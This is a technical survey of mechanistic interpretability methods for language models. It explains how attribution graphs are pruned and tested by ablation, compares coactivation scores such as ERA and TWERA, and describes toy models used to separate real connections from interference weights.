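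*DifFRACT*, which studies an image-generating model, describes an edge that seems harmful. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph for a feature that represents blue also contained features for red, with contributions 10 to 100 times weaker than the strongest. Such models sometimes give an object the colour of its neighbour, and *DifFRACT* tests whether these edges could be the reason. On 16 prompts with a red and a blue object, strongly amplifying the red features turned the blue object red in 25% of images and the surroundings red in 62.5%. So the path can carry the wrong colour, but the amplification was artificial and does not show how often the path normally causes the error. Anyone trying to explain the error would need to keep these weak edges, even though they could be dropped when explaining why the cup is usually blue.

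Deciding whether a connection is functional would require more prompts, because the same connection can hurt on one prompt and help on most others. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which record what happened in one run rather than a general algorithm. The graphs also omit features that were inactive because something suppressed them, even if their absence was important.

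Ameisen and colleagues accept these limits because pruning increases the signal-to-noise ratio of manual interpretation, and they test particular claims afterwards by ablation and similar interventions. A transcoder with fewer active features would also give a smaller graph, but Lindsey and colleagues found it better to combine this approach with pruning. They estimate that, for the best replacement score at a given graph size, the transcoder should start with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph needs.

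Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the diagram for this prompt shows three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the right letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues did not calculate completeness or replacement for such diagrams, because they had deliberately left out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as the features that indicate a maths problem in prompts about addition.

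## Testing connections by ablation

Ablation gives more direct evidence that a connection matters than an influence score does, because ablation intervenes in the model itself, while the score is calculated from the graph. The simplest method is to remove each edge in turn and keep the ones whose removal makes a difference. This takes too long with millions of edges on a single prompt, so researchers estimate most of the effects. Even exact results for single edges can mislead researchers about which edges are safe to remove together.

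### Sparse feature circuits

A year before attribution graphs appeared, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used estimated effects to choose both the features and the edges of a graph. The features came from sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small open model. Error nodes represent the part of each activation that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

Their prompts come in pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". For a feature with activation a, the indirect effect is

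IE = m(first prompt, with a set to its value on the second prompt) − m(first prompt).

If the swap moves m from −2 to −0.5, the indirect effect is 1.5, and the feature evidently carries information about whether the subject is plural.

An exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every feature. A cheaper estimate multiplies the gradient of m by the change in a:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a on the second prompt − a on the first).

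This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all features together, but it assumes that m responds linearly to a. Suppose m stays constant until a reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each unit increase in a. If the swap raises a from 0.5 to 1.5, the true effect is 0.5, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at the starting point is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore average the gradient over ten points between the two values, which gives an estimate of 0.5 here. In Pythia, averaging mattered mostly in the earliest layers, where the single-gradient estimate was too low.

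For an edge from u to d, the simple form of the estimate has one more factor:

IE(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (change in u).

If u and d belong to the residual stream at successive layers, the method subtracts the paths through attention and MLP features in between. It then averages the effects over all example pairs and keeps the nodes and edges whose mean effects exceed their respective thresholds in absolute value. Because the sign is ignored, an edge that pushes towards the wrong verb can survive. An edge that raises m by 0.2 on half the examples and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half has a mean effect of zero, so the rule drops it even though it matters on every example.

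To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. They also measure completeness, which is a different quantity from the completeness score for attribution graphs. Here it is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, and it should be close to 0.

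On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This contrast may not be general, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too. Removing just a few nodes from the smaller circuit destroyed the performance. But the small circuits include error nodes, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpret in detail has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Shi and colleagues point out that the interpretable part of the model depends on the rest, which people can't interpret.

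Both measures also ablate nodes rather than edges. Every connection between two surviving nodes keeps working during the test, including those below the edge threshold, so even a faithfulness of 1 would not show that the discarded edges were unimportant.

A large effect also doesn't mean that the model should use a feature. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They used the features' effects to find which ones the classifier relied on, then ablated those that a person judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

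### Ablation tests of attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues choose edges by influence, then use ablation as a check. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence score predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

They then tested pairs of features on 20 prompts, ablating each source and recording how much the activation of each later feature changed. The source's influence on the target, summed over all paths, had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured change, so the two rankings share about half their variance. Few pairs had a large influence and no measured effect, or the reverse. Influence is a useful guide, but the comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether a source excites or suppresses its target.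 It is also weak evidence about any single edge, because a source can affect its target along many paths.

A broader test compares how the original model and the replacement model respond to the same small change. Both keep their attention patterns fixed, and the replacement model includes the error terms, so the two agree exactly before the change. One layer later, the changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even an ideally scaled prediction misses 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the squared size of the true change.

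The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Predictions of a change's size deteriorated more than predictions of its direction, and larger transcoders made the problem worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model doesn't recompute the normalization factors. A graph's predictions are therefore more reliable for the next layer or two than for a long chain.

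In one of their case studies, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, it confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since the model would add 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The graph correctly showed a separate path for the last digit, but it didn't show exactly how the model would behave without part of that path.

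These interventions are also stronger than simple removal. The researchers usually change a whole group of features, often to a negative multiple of their normal activation, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the single feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times its normal value had a clear effect. Such a test can confirm the direction of an effect, but it gives little information about how much the connection contributes at its normal strength.

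### Why a direct edge nearly always passes

Suppose feature A contributes 3 to the input of feature B through a direct connection. If the intervention removes what A writes while attention patterns and normalization stay fixed, B's input falls by 3, because the intervention uses the same decoder and encoder vectors that produced the 3. Ameisen and colleagues note that the drop is guaranteed to match the contribution if the intervention ends at the layer where B reads, and nearly guaranteed otherwise.

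An interference edge would also pass this test. If the connection were an accident of overlapping directions, removing A would still lower B's input by 3. The test confirms the graph's arithmetic but does not show whether the model benefits from the connection.

The effects downstream of B are a real test of the graph. Suppose the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain token more likely. Whether the prediction for C holds depends on how the original model's MLP layers respond to the change in B. It may fail if B doesn't correspond to anything those layers use.

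The intervention has to end early enough for these later effects to appear. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and changing each of them separately could count its effect twice, because the output of layer 3 may already respond to the change at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding them at those values. But if the range covers layers 1 to 5 and B is in layer 3, the fixed outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least part of B's effect. A shorter range preserves more of the later effects but leaves out some of what A writes.

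### Why single ablations mislead about sets

Suppose a feature's activation equals its input above a threshold of 1 and is zero below it. The feature receives 0.9 from its strong connections and 0.03 from each of twenty weak ones, for a total of 1.5. Removing one weak connection lowers the activation by 2%, so a rule that tests connections one at a time would probably discard all twenty. But removing all twenty lowers the input to 0.9, which turns the feature off.

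Single ablations can also overstate a source's contribution. If the same feature receives 0.6 from each of two sources, removing either one turns it off, so each seems responsible for the whole activation of 1.2. With three such sources, removing one lowers the activation by only 0.6, from 1.8 to 1.2, but removing two lowers it by 1.8 and turns the feature off.

The rest of the model may also compensate for an ablation. Features that were inactive can become active and restore part of what the ablation removed, so the measured effect can be small even when the connection normally matters a lot.

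Chen and colleagues found this to be a practical problem in *PIE*, where they compared ways of choosing features from cross-layer transcoders. One method ranked features by the effect of replacing each one singly. Many had no measurable effect, which Chen and colleagues attribute to redundancy and compensation. On average, only about 255 features in Llama-3.2-1B and 185 in Gemma-2-2B had a nonzero effect. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the KL divergence from the original model was as follows:

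| Model | Ranking method | 50 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Single replacement | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gradient-based | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Single replacement | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gradient-based | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Single replacement did slightly better with 50 features, but the next 150 hardly helped. Features with no effect tie for last place, so the choice becomes arbitrary once the features with an effect run out. This can't fully explain the result for Llama, which had more than 200 features with some effect. Small single effects seem to be a poor guide to which features will help when added to a set.

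With the gradient-based ranking, 100 features matched the original model about as well as 4,000 active features chosen at random, so the earlier result doesn't mean that most active features are individually important.

Chen and colleagues reranked features using their pairwise interactions, which can be positive or negative. In Llama, a feature for tokens that start with "J" had an interaction of +0.156 with a later feature for given names. Its interaction with a feature for "Jacob" was −0.375, which suggests that the two features partly duplicate each other. The first ranking would have dropped the "J" feature, but its positive interactions moved it above the cutoff.

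Edges can interact in the same ways, but a graph of 10,000 edges has about 50 million pairs, and testing them all still wouldn't reveal the twenty weak connections in the example above. Testing every subset of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, or about a million for 20 components.

### Learning the order of removal

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking instead of testing subsets exhaustively. Every component, which may be a node or an edge, gets a score that starts at zero. Each training step then goes as follows:

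1. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and a pair of prompts with different correct answers.
2. Give each component a weight α = σ(score + c), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choose c so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, replacing each component's value by α times its computed value plus (1 − α) times its value on the second prompt.
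4. Measure how well the model still prefers the first prompt's answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With k = 1, their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With k = 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Increasing k raises every weight but keeps the order the same, so the final ranking gives a nested series of circuits, one for each size.

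Because each step alters many components at once, the scores can reflect some of the redundancy that single ablations miss. However, gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best set, and the best 100 edges need not include the best 50. The second limitation may not matter much in practice, because Arora and colleagues found that two older methods, which learn a separate selection for each size, also produced nearly nested sets.

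The edge version scored 5.6 on average on the circuit-localization part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The tasks include choosing the right name, doing arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

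A score of 5.6 therefore means that the reduced models typically prefer the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. Removing components that push towards the wrong answer would have this effect. Such removal is useful for finding connections that help with a task, but the reduced model doesn't faithfully represent a full model that also contains harmful connections. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* similarly warns about optimizing only for small circuits and good task performance. The KL divergence that Chen and colleagues use doesn't reward this kind of improvement, because it is lowest when the output matches the original model's.

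Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark score can far exceed 1 and that large circuits dominate it. They add a measure of how often the right answer still scores highest, which gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their method did better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others. Integrated gradients is the averaged-gradient estimate that Marks and colleagues also use.

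The benchmark's edges connect whole attention heads and MLP blocks rather than features. At that level, ablating components one at a time ranked MLP blocks similarly to the learned rankings. Single ablations may work better there because a whole block is harder to replace than one feature among thousands. The benchmark results are therefore only indirect evidence about feature graphs. A separate test of the method on interference weights uses toy models.

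### Errors that come before pruning

A pruned graph can be wrong because pruning removed something important, or because the transcoder never represented the model's computation correctly. On test prompts that the original model gets right with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model built from the largest 18L transcoder, without error terms or frozen attention, chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. Adding error terms makes the two models agree exactly on a given prompt, but their mechanisms can still differ.

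Comparing three models under the same intervention would help separate transcoder error from pruning error. Suppose that suppressing a feature lowers a token's score by 5 in the original model, by 3 in the unpruned replacement model and by 2 in the pruned one. The transcoder then accounts for a discrepancy of 2 and pruning for a further 1. A single comparison between the original and the pruned replacement model, like the KL divergence in *PIE*, can't distinguish the two errors.

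Cross-layer transcoders are prone to representing a computation that takes several layers as a single step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with four binary inputs, a, b, c and d. The model's first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer combines the two results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Single-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

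The training objective encourages such shortcuts. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the sparsity penalty on an active feature grows with the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. Four decoder vectors of length 1 form a vector of length 2, not 4. Once an early feature is active, having it write to more layers can therefore add less to the penalty than activating new features in those layers.

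Suppose A causes B and B causes C, but the transcoder has no feature for B and the graph shows an edge from A to C. No pruning threshold can restore the missing step. Ablation may seem to confirm the edge, because removing A changes C in the original model through B. To expose the mistake, a researcher would have to change B while holding A fixed.

It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With single-layer transcoders, the graph has a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another, while the cross-layer graph replaces the repeated Copenhagen features with ones in layer 1. If the original model contains the chain, the cross-layer graph fails to show it.

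*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a sharper disagreement between cross-layer and single-layer graphs for Gemma-2-2B, which continues a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggests that the model has simply memorized the text. The single-layer graph also contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" in the real licence and shifted it towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing", in an invented one. This evidence favours the single-layer account but is not conclusive, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

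Single-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained them to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one data point with three nonzero inputs made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that exact point. Using one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty and still gives the right output for that point. But each of the three outputs then depends on all three inputs, rather than on just one as in the original network. Changing one input and watching the other two outputs would reveal the difference.

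Olah therefore penalized the transcoder for responding differently from the original to small changes in the input. This removed the false feature, though some of the others remained slightly distorted. He doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match these responses perfectly, because he expects some of them to be side effects of superposition, and an exact match would reproduce that interference.

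## A "say a game name" feature: filtering connections by coactivation

A researcher could find out what usually excites a feature by combining attribution graphs from many prompts or by reading the virtual weights directly. Ameisen and colleagues read the virtual weights of 18L and found them much easier to interpret after accounting for which features are active together.

Their main example is a feature that promotes the names of games. They first listed its largest positive and negative virtual weights, but many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. They then reordered the connections using a score that includes coactivation. Many unrelated features dropped off the list, and many more of the top connections made sense. The two most sensible connections on the first list, with another "say a game name" feature and with a feature for ultimate frisbee,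 were also on the second.

Some of this improvement comes from sorting by coactivation. Features that are active on the same tokens tend to have related meanings, so a list sorted partly this way would look more sensible even if the weights were random. The two connections that appear on both lists are better evidence that the weights contain useful information, because they stood out by weight alone. A stricter test would shuffle the virtual weights, recalculate the scores and check whether the new list looked any worse.

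Large weights between features that are never active together are unsurprising. If the target stays off even when the source is active, a positive weight between them has no effect on the output, so training does little to constrain it. Olah and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small network with two sets of 100 features. On any input, two features from one set were active and the other set was inactive. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative.

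### Two scores based on coactivation

The simpler of the two scores, the expected residual attribution (ERA), takes the contribution formula from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* and averages it over a dataset:

ERA(s, t) = E[ 1(a(t) > 0) × a(s) ] × V(s, t)

Here E is the average over all tokens in the dataset, and 1(a(t) > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 when it is not. ERA is the average value the edge from s to t would have if we drew an attribution graph for every token, left out the paths through attention, and counted a missing edge as zero.

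ERA treats every token on which the target is active in the same way, however weak the activation. But weak activations are often ambiguous, because a feature that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to several unrelated things when weakly active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

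TWERA(s, t) = ( E[ a(t) × a(s) ] / E[ a(t) ] ) × V(s, t)

The fraction, which can be called the coactivation factor, is the average of the source's activation across tokens, weighted by the target's activation on each token.

Suppose a target has activation 1 on eight of 1,000 tokens, activation 10 on two others, and is off on the rest. One source has activation 5 on the eight weak tokens, and another has activation 5 on the two strong ones. Both have a virtual weight of 0.1. ERA is 0.004 for the first source and 0.001 for the second, because the first is active with the target four times as often. TWERA is about 0.14 for the first and 0.36 for the second, which reverses their order.

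Dividing by E[a(t)] also removes the effect of how often the target is active. Adding a million tokens on which the target is never active lowers ERA for all of the target's inputs but leaves TWERA unchanged. This makes it easier to compare the inputs of a rare feature with those of a common one.

TWERA can differ greatly from the virtual weight. For example, a pair of features with a virtual weight of 2 that are never active together has a coactivation factor of 0, so its TWERA is 0. A pair with a virtual weight of only 0.02 but a coactivation factor of 50 has a TWERA of 1. Sorting by weight size would put the first pair far ahead of the second, while sorting by TWERA puts it at the bottom.

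Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, in which an extremely small weight had a high TWERA. They consider this a drawback of the method, because TWERA not only removes large interference weights but also reorders the remaining connections, mainly by coactivation.

A small weight doesn't always mean a weak connection, which weakens the objection. A source with activation 50 and a weight of 0.02 adds 1 to the target's input. The weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling a source's activations and halving its decoder vectors leaves its output unchanged but halves its virtual weights. In the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the sparsity penalty depends on the product of a feature's activation and the length of its decoder vectors, so it doesn't determine how to divide that product between them. A weight of 0.02 with a factor of 50 may therefore be the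 same connection as a weight of 1 with a factor of 1, and TWERA is 1 for both.

A more serious problem is that neither score uses the tokens where the target is inactive. Suppose one source has activation 50 on every token and a weight of 0.02, so it always adds 1 to the target's input, like a bias. Another source is active only in text about games, where it adds 0.8. TWERA ranks the constant source first, although only the games source helps determine when the target is active.

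### How often large weights go unused

To see whether the game-name feature was typical, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features that were active on addition prompts and appeared in pruned attribution graphs, taking equal numbers from each layer. They calculated every virtual weight into and out of these features, then checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data. They call a weight "unused" if its two features were never active together in that data.

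Most of the weights were small, and most of the smallest were unused. When the researchers grouped the weights by size, many of the groups near zero had fewer than 10% of their pairs ever active together. But even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were unused.

Only one weight in a million lies beyond that percentile. If the researchers used the 18L transcoder with 10 million features, their sample had nearly 10 billion connections, and the top millionth would be about 10,000, or ten for each sampled feature. Someone sorting connections by size would look at these first.

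Ameisen and colleagues say this suggests interference but isn't conclusive, because their sample may not include the tokens on which a connection matters. For example, if two features are active together on one token in 100 million, and tokens are independent, there is about a 22% chance that they are never active together in 150 million tokens. In a trillion tokens of training text, they would be active together about 10,000 times.

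The sample is also small compared with the number of possible pairs. With fewer than 4,000 active pairs per token, 150 million tokens contain fewer than 600 billion active pairs. Even without repeats, that is only about 1% of the 50 trillion possible pairs, so nearly all pairs must go unused, whether or not they are useful. The 1,000 sampled features may be more common than average, but low rates of use among small weights are still weak evidence of interference. Unused weights at the top of the range are stronger evidence, because a strong functional connection should join features that often occur together.

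A large weight that is never used may still come from a real similarity in meaning rather than an accident of shared dimensions. Transcoders often split one concept into several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Suppose one "say during" feature is active in historical writing and another in scientific writing, and that they have similar encoder vectors. An earlier feature that excites the historical one would then also have a large weight to the scientific one, even if the earlier feature and the scientific one were never active together.

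Coactivation also doesn't show that a connection is useful, since two features can be active together on thousands of tokens while the connection between them makes the prediction slightly worse each time. The share of weights that are unused therefore doesn't estimate the share that are interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which shares an author with the original study, later said the suggestion that unused weights are interference was made "without further evidence".

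### Restricting the graph to addition

Another way to reduce interference is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept only features active on at least 10 of the prompts and drew the graph of virtual weights between them, without adjusting for coactivation. In 18L, this left 2,931 features, or about 4.3 million pairs.

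The small domain also makes it possible to describe the features exactly. A 100-by-100 grid, with one cell for each combination of a and b, shows every addition problem on which a feature is active. The researchers could explain most of the edges by comparing the grids of the two features each edge connects.

The graph contains three main kinds of features. "Add" features detect one of the two numbers, or a property of it such as a final 6. They excite lookup-table features, which detect combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup-table features excite sum features, such as one for results ending in 5, and these promote the matching outputs. Some connections skip a step. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 also directly promotes answers ending in 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku has similar kinds of features, though those in 18L are less precise.

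There is a mathematical reason to expect lookup-table features. If a feature reads the two numbers, a and b, separately, its input is the sum of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b. Its total input on 1+4 and 2+3 therefore equals its total input on 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature is above its threshold on both of the first two problems, it must also be above it on at least one of the other two, where the answer isn't 5. No such feature can detect a sum of 5 in a single step, so some connections through intermediate features must be functional, at least in the transcoder, though this argument doesn't show which ones.

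Restricting the graph works partly because it removes features unrelated to addition, along with every chance connection to them. This filter is looser than TWERA because it doesn't require both features in a pair to be active together. A feature for sums ending in 5 and one for sums ending in 6 would each be active on 1,000 prompts but never on the same one, and the graph would still include any weight between them. This keeps some unused weights, but also negative weights that may be useful.

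The minimum of 10 prompts can also exclude relevant features. Only six of the prompts have a sum of exactly 5, so a feature active only on those six would be missing from the graph, along with all its connections.

The success with addition may not carry over to other subjects. In most domains, researchers can't list every possible input, and even for addition, the researchers misread some features when they had only examples of ordinary text. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it, when it represented the combination of 6 and 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common in cases such as dozens of similar features for refusing requests. They do report some success in that area, where features for "harmful requests" had virtual weights from features for many specific categories of harm.

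An edge that people can explain isn't necessarily functional, either. A stronger test would remove the edges that the researchers couldn't explain and check whether the model still adds correctly. 18L gets 98.6% of these problems right, so a drop in accuracy would be easy to detect.

### What coactivation scores leave out

Golimblevskaia and colleagues criticize TWERA for depending on the dataset, and this dependence can reverse the order of two connections. Suppose one connection has a weight of 0.1 and a coactivation factor of 4 in computer code but 0.5 in news articles. Its TWERA is 0.4 on code and 0.05 on news. A second connection into the same target has a weight of 0.3 and a factor of 0.8 in both, so its TWERA is 0.24 in both. The first connection ranks higher on code, and the second ranks higher on news.

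Both rankings are correct for the text they describe, but treating either as a general description of the model is a problem. The best remedy is to use text that resembles the model's training data. Using data also helps because a score based on coactivation would probably have excluded the misleading token weights of the Gemma feature that responds to "all".

Both scores also ignore paths through attention. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", information has to move from "Jordan" to "of" before the model can answer "basketball". If one feature is active only at "Jordan" and another only at "of", they are never active on the same token, so ERA and TWERA are both zero. An attribution graph could still show a strong edge between them. Researchers could calculate a separate weight for each attention head, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that they would need to know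 what determines where each head attends, and would still miss paths that run through several heads in a row.

Averaging also hides connections that matter only on rare inputs. Suppose a source is present for 0.1% of a target's total activation. On those tokens it has activation 10 and a weight of 0.5, so it adds 5 to the target's input and may be the only reason the target is active. Its coactivation factor is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which gives a TWERA of 0.005. A chance connection with a weight of 0.01, from a source that has activation 1 whenever the target is active, has a TWERA of 0.01. Any cutoff between these two scores would drop the first connection and keep the chance one. The scores can also miss a source that suppresses its target, because the two may never be active together.

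Finally, the scores don't show whether a connection improves the model's predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats ERA and TWERA as approximations of effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the output distribution, for better or worse. Even that approximation assumes that a weight with a large effect on an internal feature also has a large effect on the output.

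The main advantage of the scores is that they take little compute, since one pass over a dataset collects the coactivation statistics without any ablation. Whether a high score identifies a functional connection is easiest to check in a model whose correct connections are known. Olah and colleagues and Arora and colleagues have both tested the scores on toy models of this kind.

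## Toy models in which the right connections are known

Olah and colleagues tested the coactivation scores by training small networks to imitate larger, sparse ones. Each larger network connects only features that should interact. The small network passes the same features through far fewer dimensions, so nearly all the features end up connected. Comparing the two networks shows which connections the small one needs and which are by-products. Olah and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

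### Two circuits to imitate

The first model reuses the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It has 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs. The network compresses the input x into a vector h of 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Elhage and colleagues used this network to study how features share dimensions. It is also a very simple circuit, in which each feature should excite its own copy and nothing else. The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. Ideally, the 100 weights that connect features to themselves would be 1 and the other 9,900 would be 0, but 100 directions can't all be perpendicular in 20 dimensions.

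When Olah and colleagues trained the network twice from different random starts, the 100 intended weights were clearly positive both times. The remaining weights were unrelated between the two networks. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and the pattern first made them suspect that some of the model's weights were interference.

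To keep this resemblance, Olah and colleagues stopped the training early, because the interference becomes more regular with full training. At a feature density of 0.25, for instance, the features form pentagons, with angles of 72 or 144 degrees between them. If the directions have length 1, every interference weight within a pentagon is either 0.31 or −0.81.

The first model is too easy in one respect, because its intended weights are mostly larger than the rest. In the language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) had sensible and senseless connections of similar size. The second toy model therefore imitates a more complicated circuit:

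y = ReLU(Ax + v)

It has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, divided into eight blocks of 16 with no connections between blocks. Within a block, about one in ten of the possible connections exists, with a strength between 0 and 1. Each input is active 30% of the time, and v subtracts 0.1 from every output. The small network has only 16 dimensions and uses separate matrices to write and read:

h = W_down x
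ŷ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The toy model's virtual weights are U = W_up W_down. Only about 205 of the 16,384 weights, or about 1%, correspond to intended connections, which are those in A. About a quarter of the intended connections are weaker than 0.25, the typical overlap between two random directions in 16 dimensions. In the trained network, intended and interference weights overlap in size, as they do in the language model. However, Olah and colleagues could not preserve all the similarities to the language model when they trained the network to convergence.

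### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. The first is the observed weight minus the ideal weight, which is the value it would have if the network could set every connection separately. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2, even though the connection is clearly useful.

Under the second definition, a weight is entirely interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies this definition to a trained transformer.

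The two definitions can disagree about the same weight. For example, an output might need to copy the first of two features, each 0 or 1, and ignore the second. The ideal weights are 1 and 0, but the small network has 0.8 and 0.2. By the first definition, the weight of 0.2 is pure interference.

Suppose the second feature is on for ten inputs, and the first is also on for nine of them. With both weights, the output is exactly 1 on those nine inputs and wrongly 0.2 on the tenth, for a total squared error of 0.04. Without the weight of 0.2, the output is 0.8 on the nine inputs and 0 on the tenth, and the error rises to 9 × 0.04 = 0.36. The weight is therefore useful by the second definition. If the two features were on together for only one of the ten inputs, the errors would swap and the weight would be harmful. The first definition gives the same answer in both cases, while the second depends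 on how often the features occur together.

Both definitions are hard to apply to a large model. The first requires estimating the ideal weights, perhaps by giving every pair of features its own adjustable weight and training further. But Olah and colleagues warn that this could add connections the model never had or change what the features represent. They suggest instead learning which weights to switch off, with a small penalty for each one kept. The second requires ablating every weight separately, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features.

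They also considered compressed sensing, which recovers a long, sparse list of numbers from a smaller set of measurements. The standard methods assume that each measurement is a weighted sum of the original numbers, but a network's weights may not combine that way. In one example, a network has to double two features but has only one dimension, so it stores one feature as positive values and the other as negative values. A single weight of 2 then doubles both. If the two features' contributions to the weight added up, the weight would be 4.

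### How the cheap scores compare

Olah and colleagues tested four scores that need no ablation: the weight's size, the two coactivation scores defined earlier (ERA and TWERA), and how often the two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it alone raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

Olah and colleagues first plotted precision, the fraction of the selected weights that are real, against recall, the fraction of the real weights selected. Recall treats every real weight as equally important, even though some lower the loss far more than others. If two of ten real weights lower the loss by 0.01 each and the other eight by 0.0002 each, a score that finds only the first two has a recall of 20% but captures 93% of the total benefit. A score that finds only the other eight has a recall of 80% but captures 7% of the benefit. Olah and colleagues therefore prefer to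 plot precision against the loss that the selected weights account for, and they call the results on this measure "much more promising".

The two circuits differ in how much coactivation can help. If the small network imitated the first circuit perfectly, each output would be active only when its own input was. With activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, TWERA would multiply an intended weight by about 0.67 and any other weight by 0.01. An interference weight would need to be about 67 times as large as an intended one to get the same score.

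In the second circuit, the inputs are active much more often, so unrelated features are frequently active together. For an output with a single intended connection of weight 0.5, TWERA multiplies that weight by about 0.73 and an unrelated weight by 0.15, so an unrelated weight only five times as large gets the same score.

Ranking connections by how often their input and output are active together can place an unrelated connection above an intended one. In the second circuit, an output with three intended connections of 0.5 is active about 57% of the time, so an unrelated input is active together with it about 17% of the time. Another output, whose only intended connection is 0.15, is active only when the connected input exceeds two thirds, which happens 10% of the time.

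### Scoring weights together

The loss accounted for in these plots is the sum of the effects of removing each weight separately. Arora and colleagues object that this ignores interactions between weights. For example, an output might receive interference weights of +0.3 and −0.3 from two features that are nearly always active together at the same strength. Removing either weight alone introduces an error, so both seem useful, but removing both changes almost nothing.

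Arora and colleagues rebuilt the second toy model and added a joint test. They kept the k highest-scoring weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss for a range of k. Besides the four original scores, they tested two versions of Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking by removing many components at once, and Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that uses random points.

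These three methods did far better than the original four on both original plots. Expected Gradients recovered the known connections in A best. When the comparison used the loss effects of single weights, all three came close to the best possible result.

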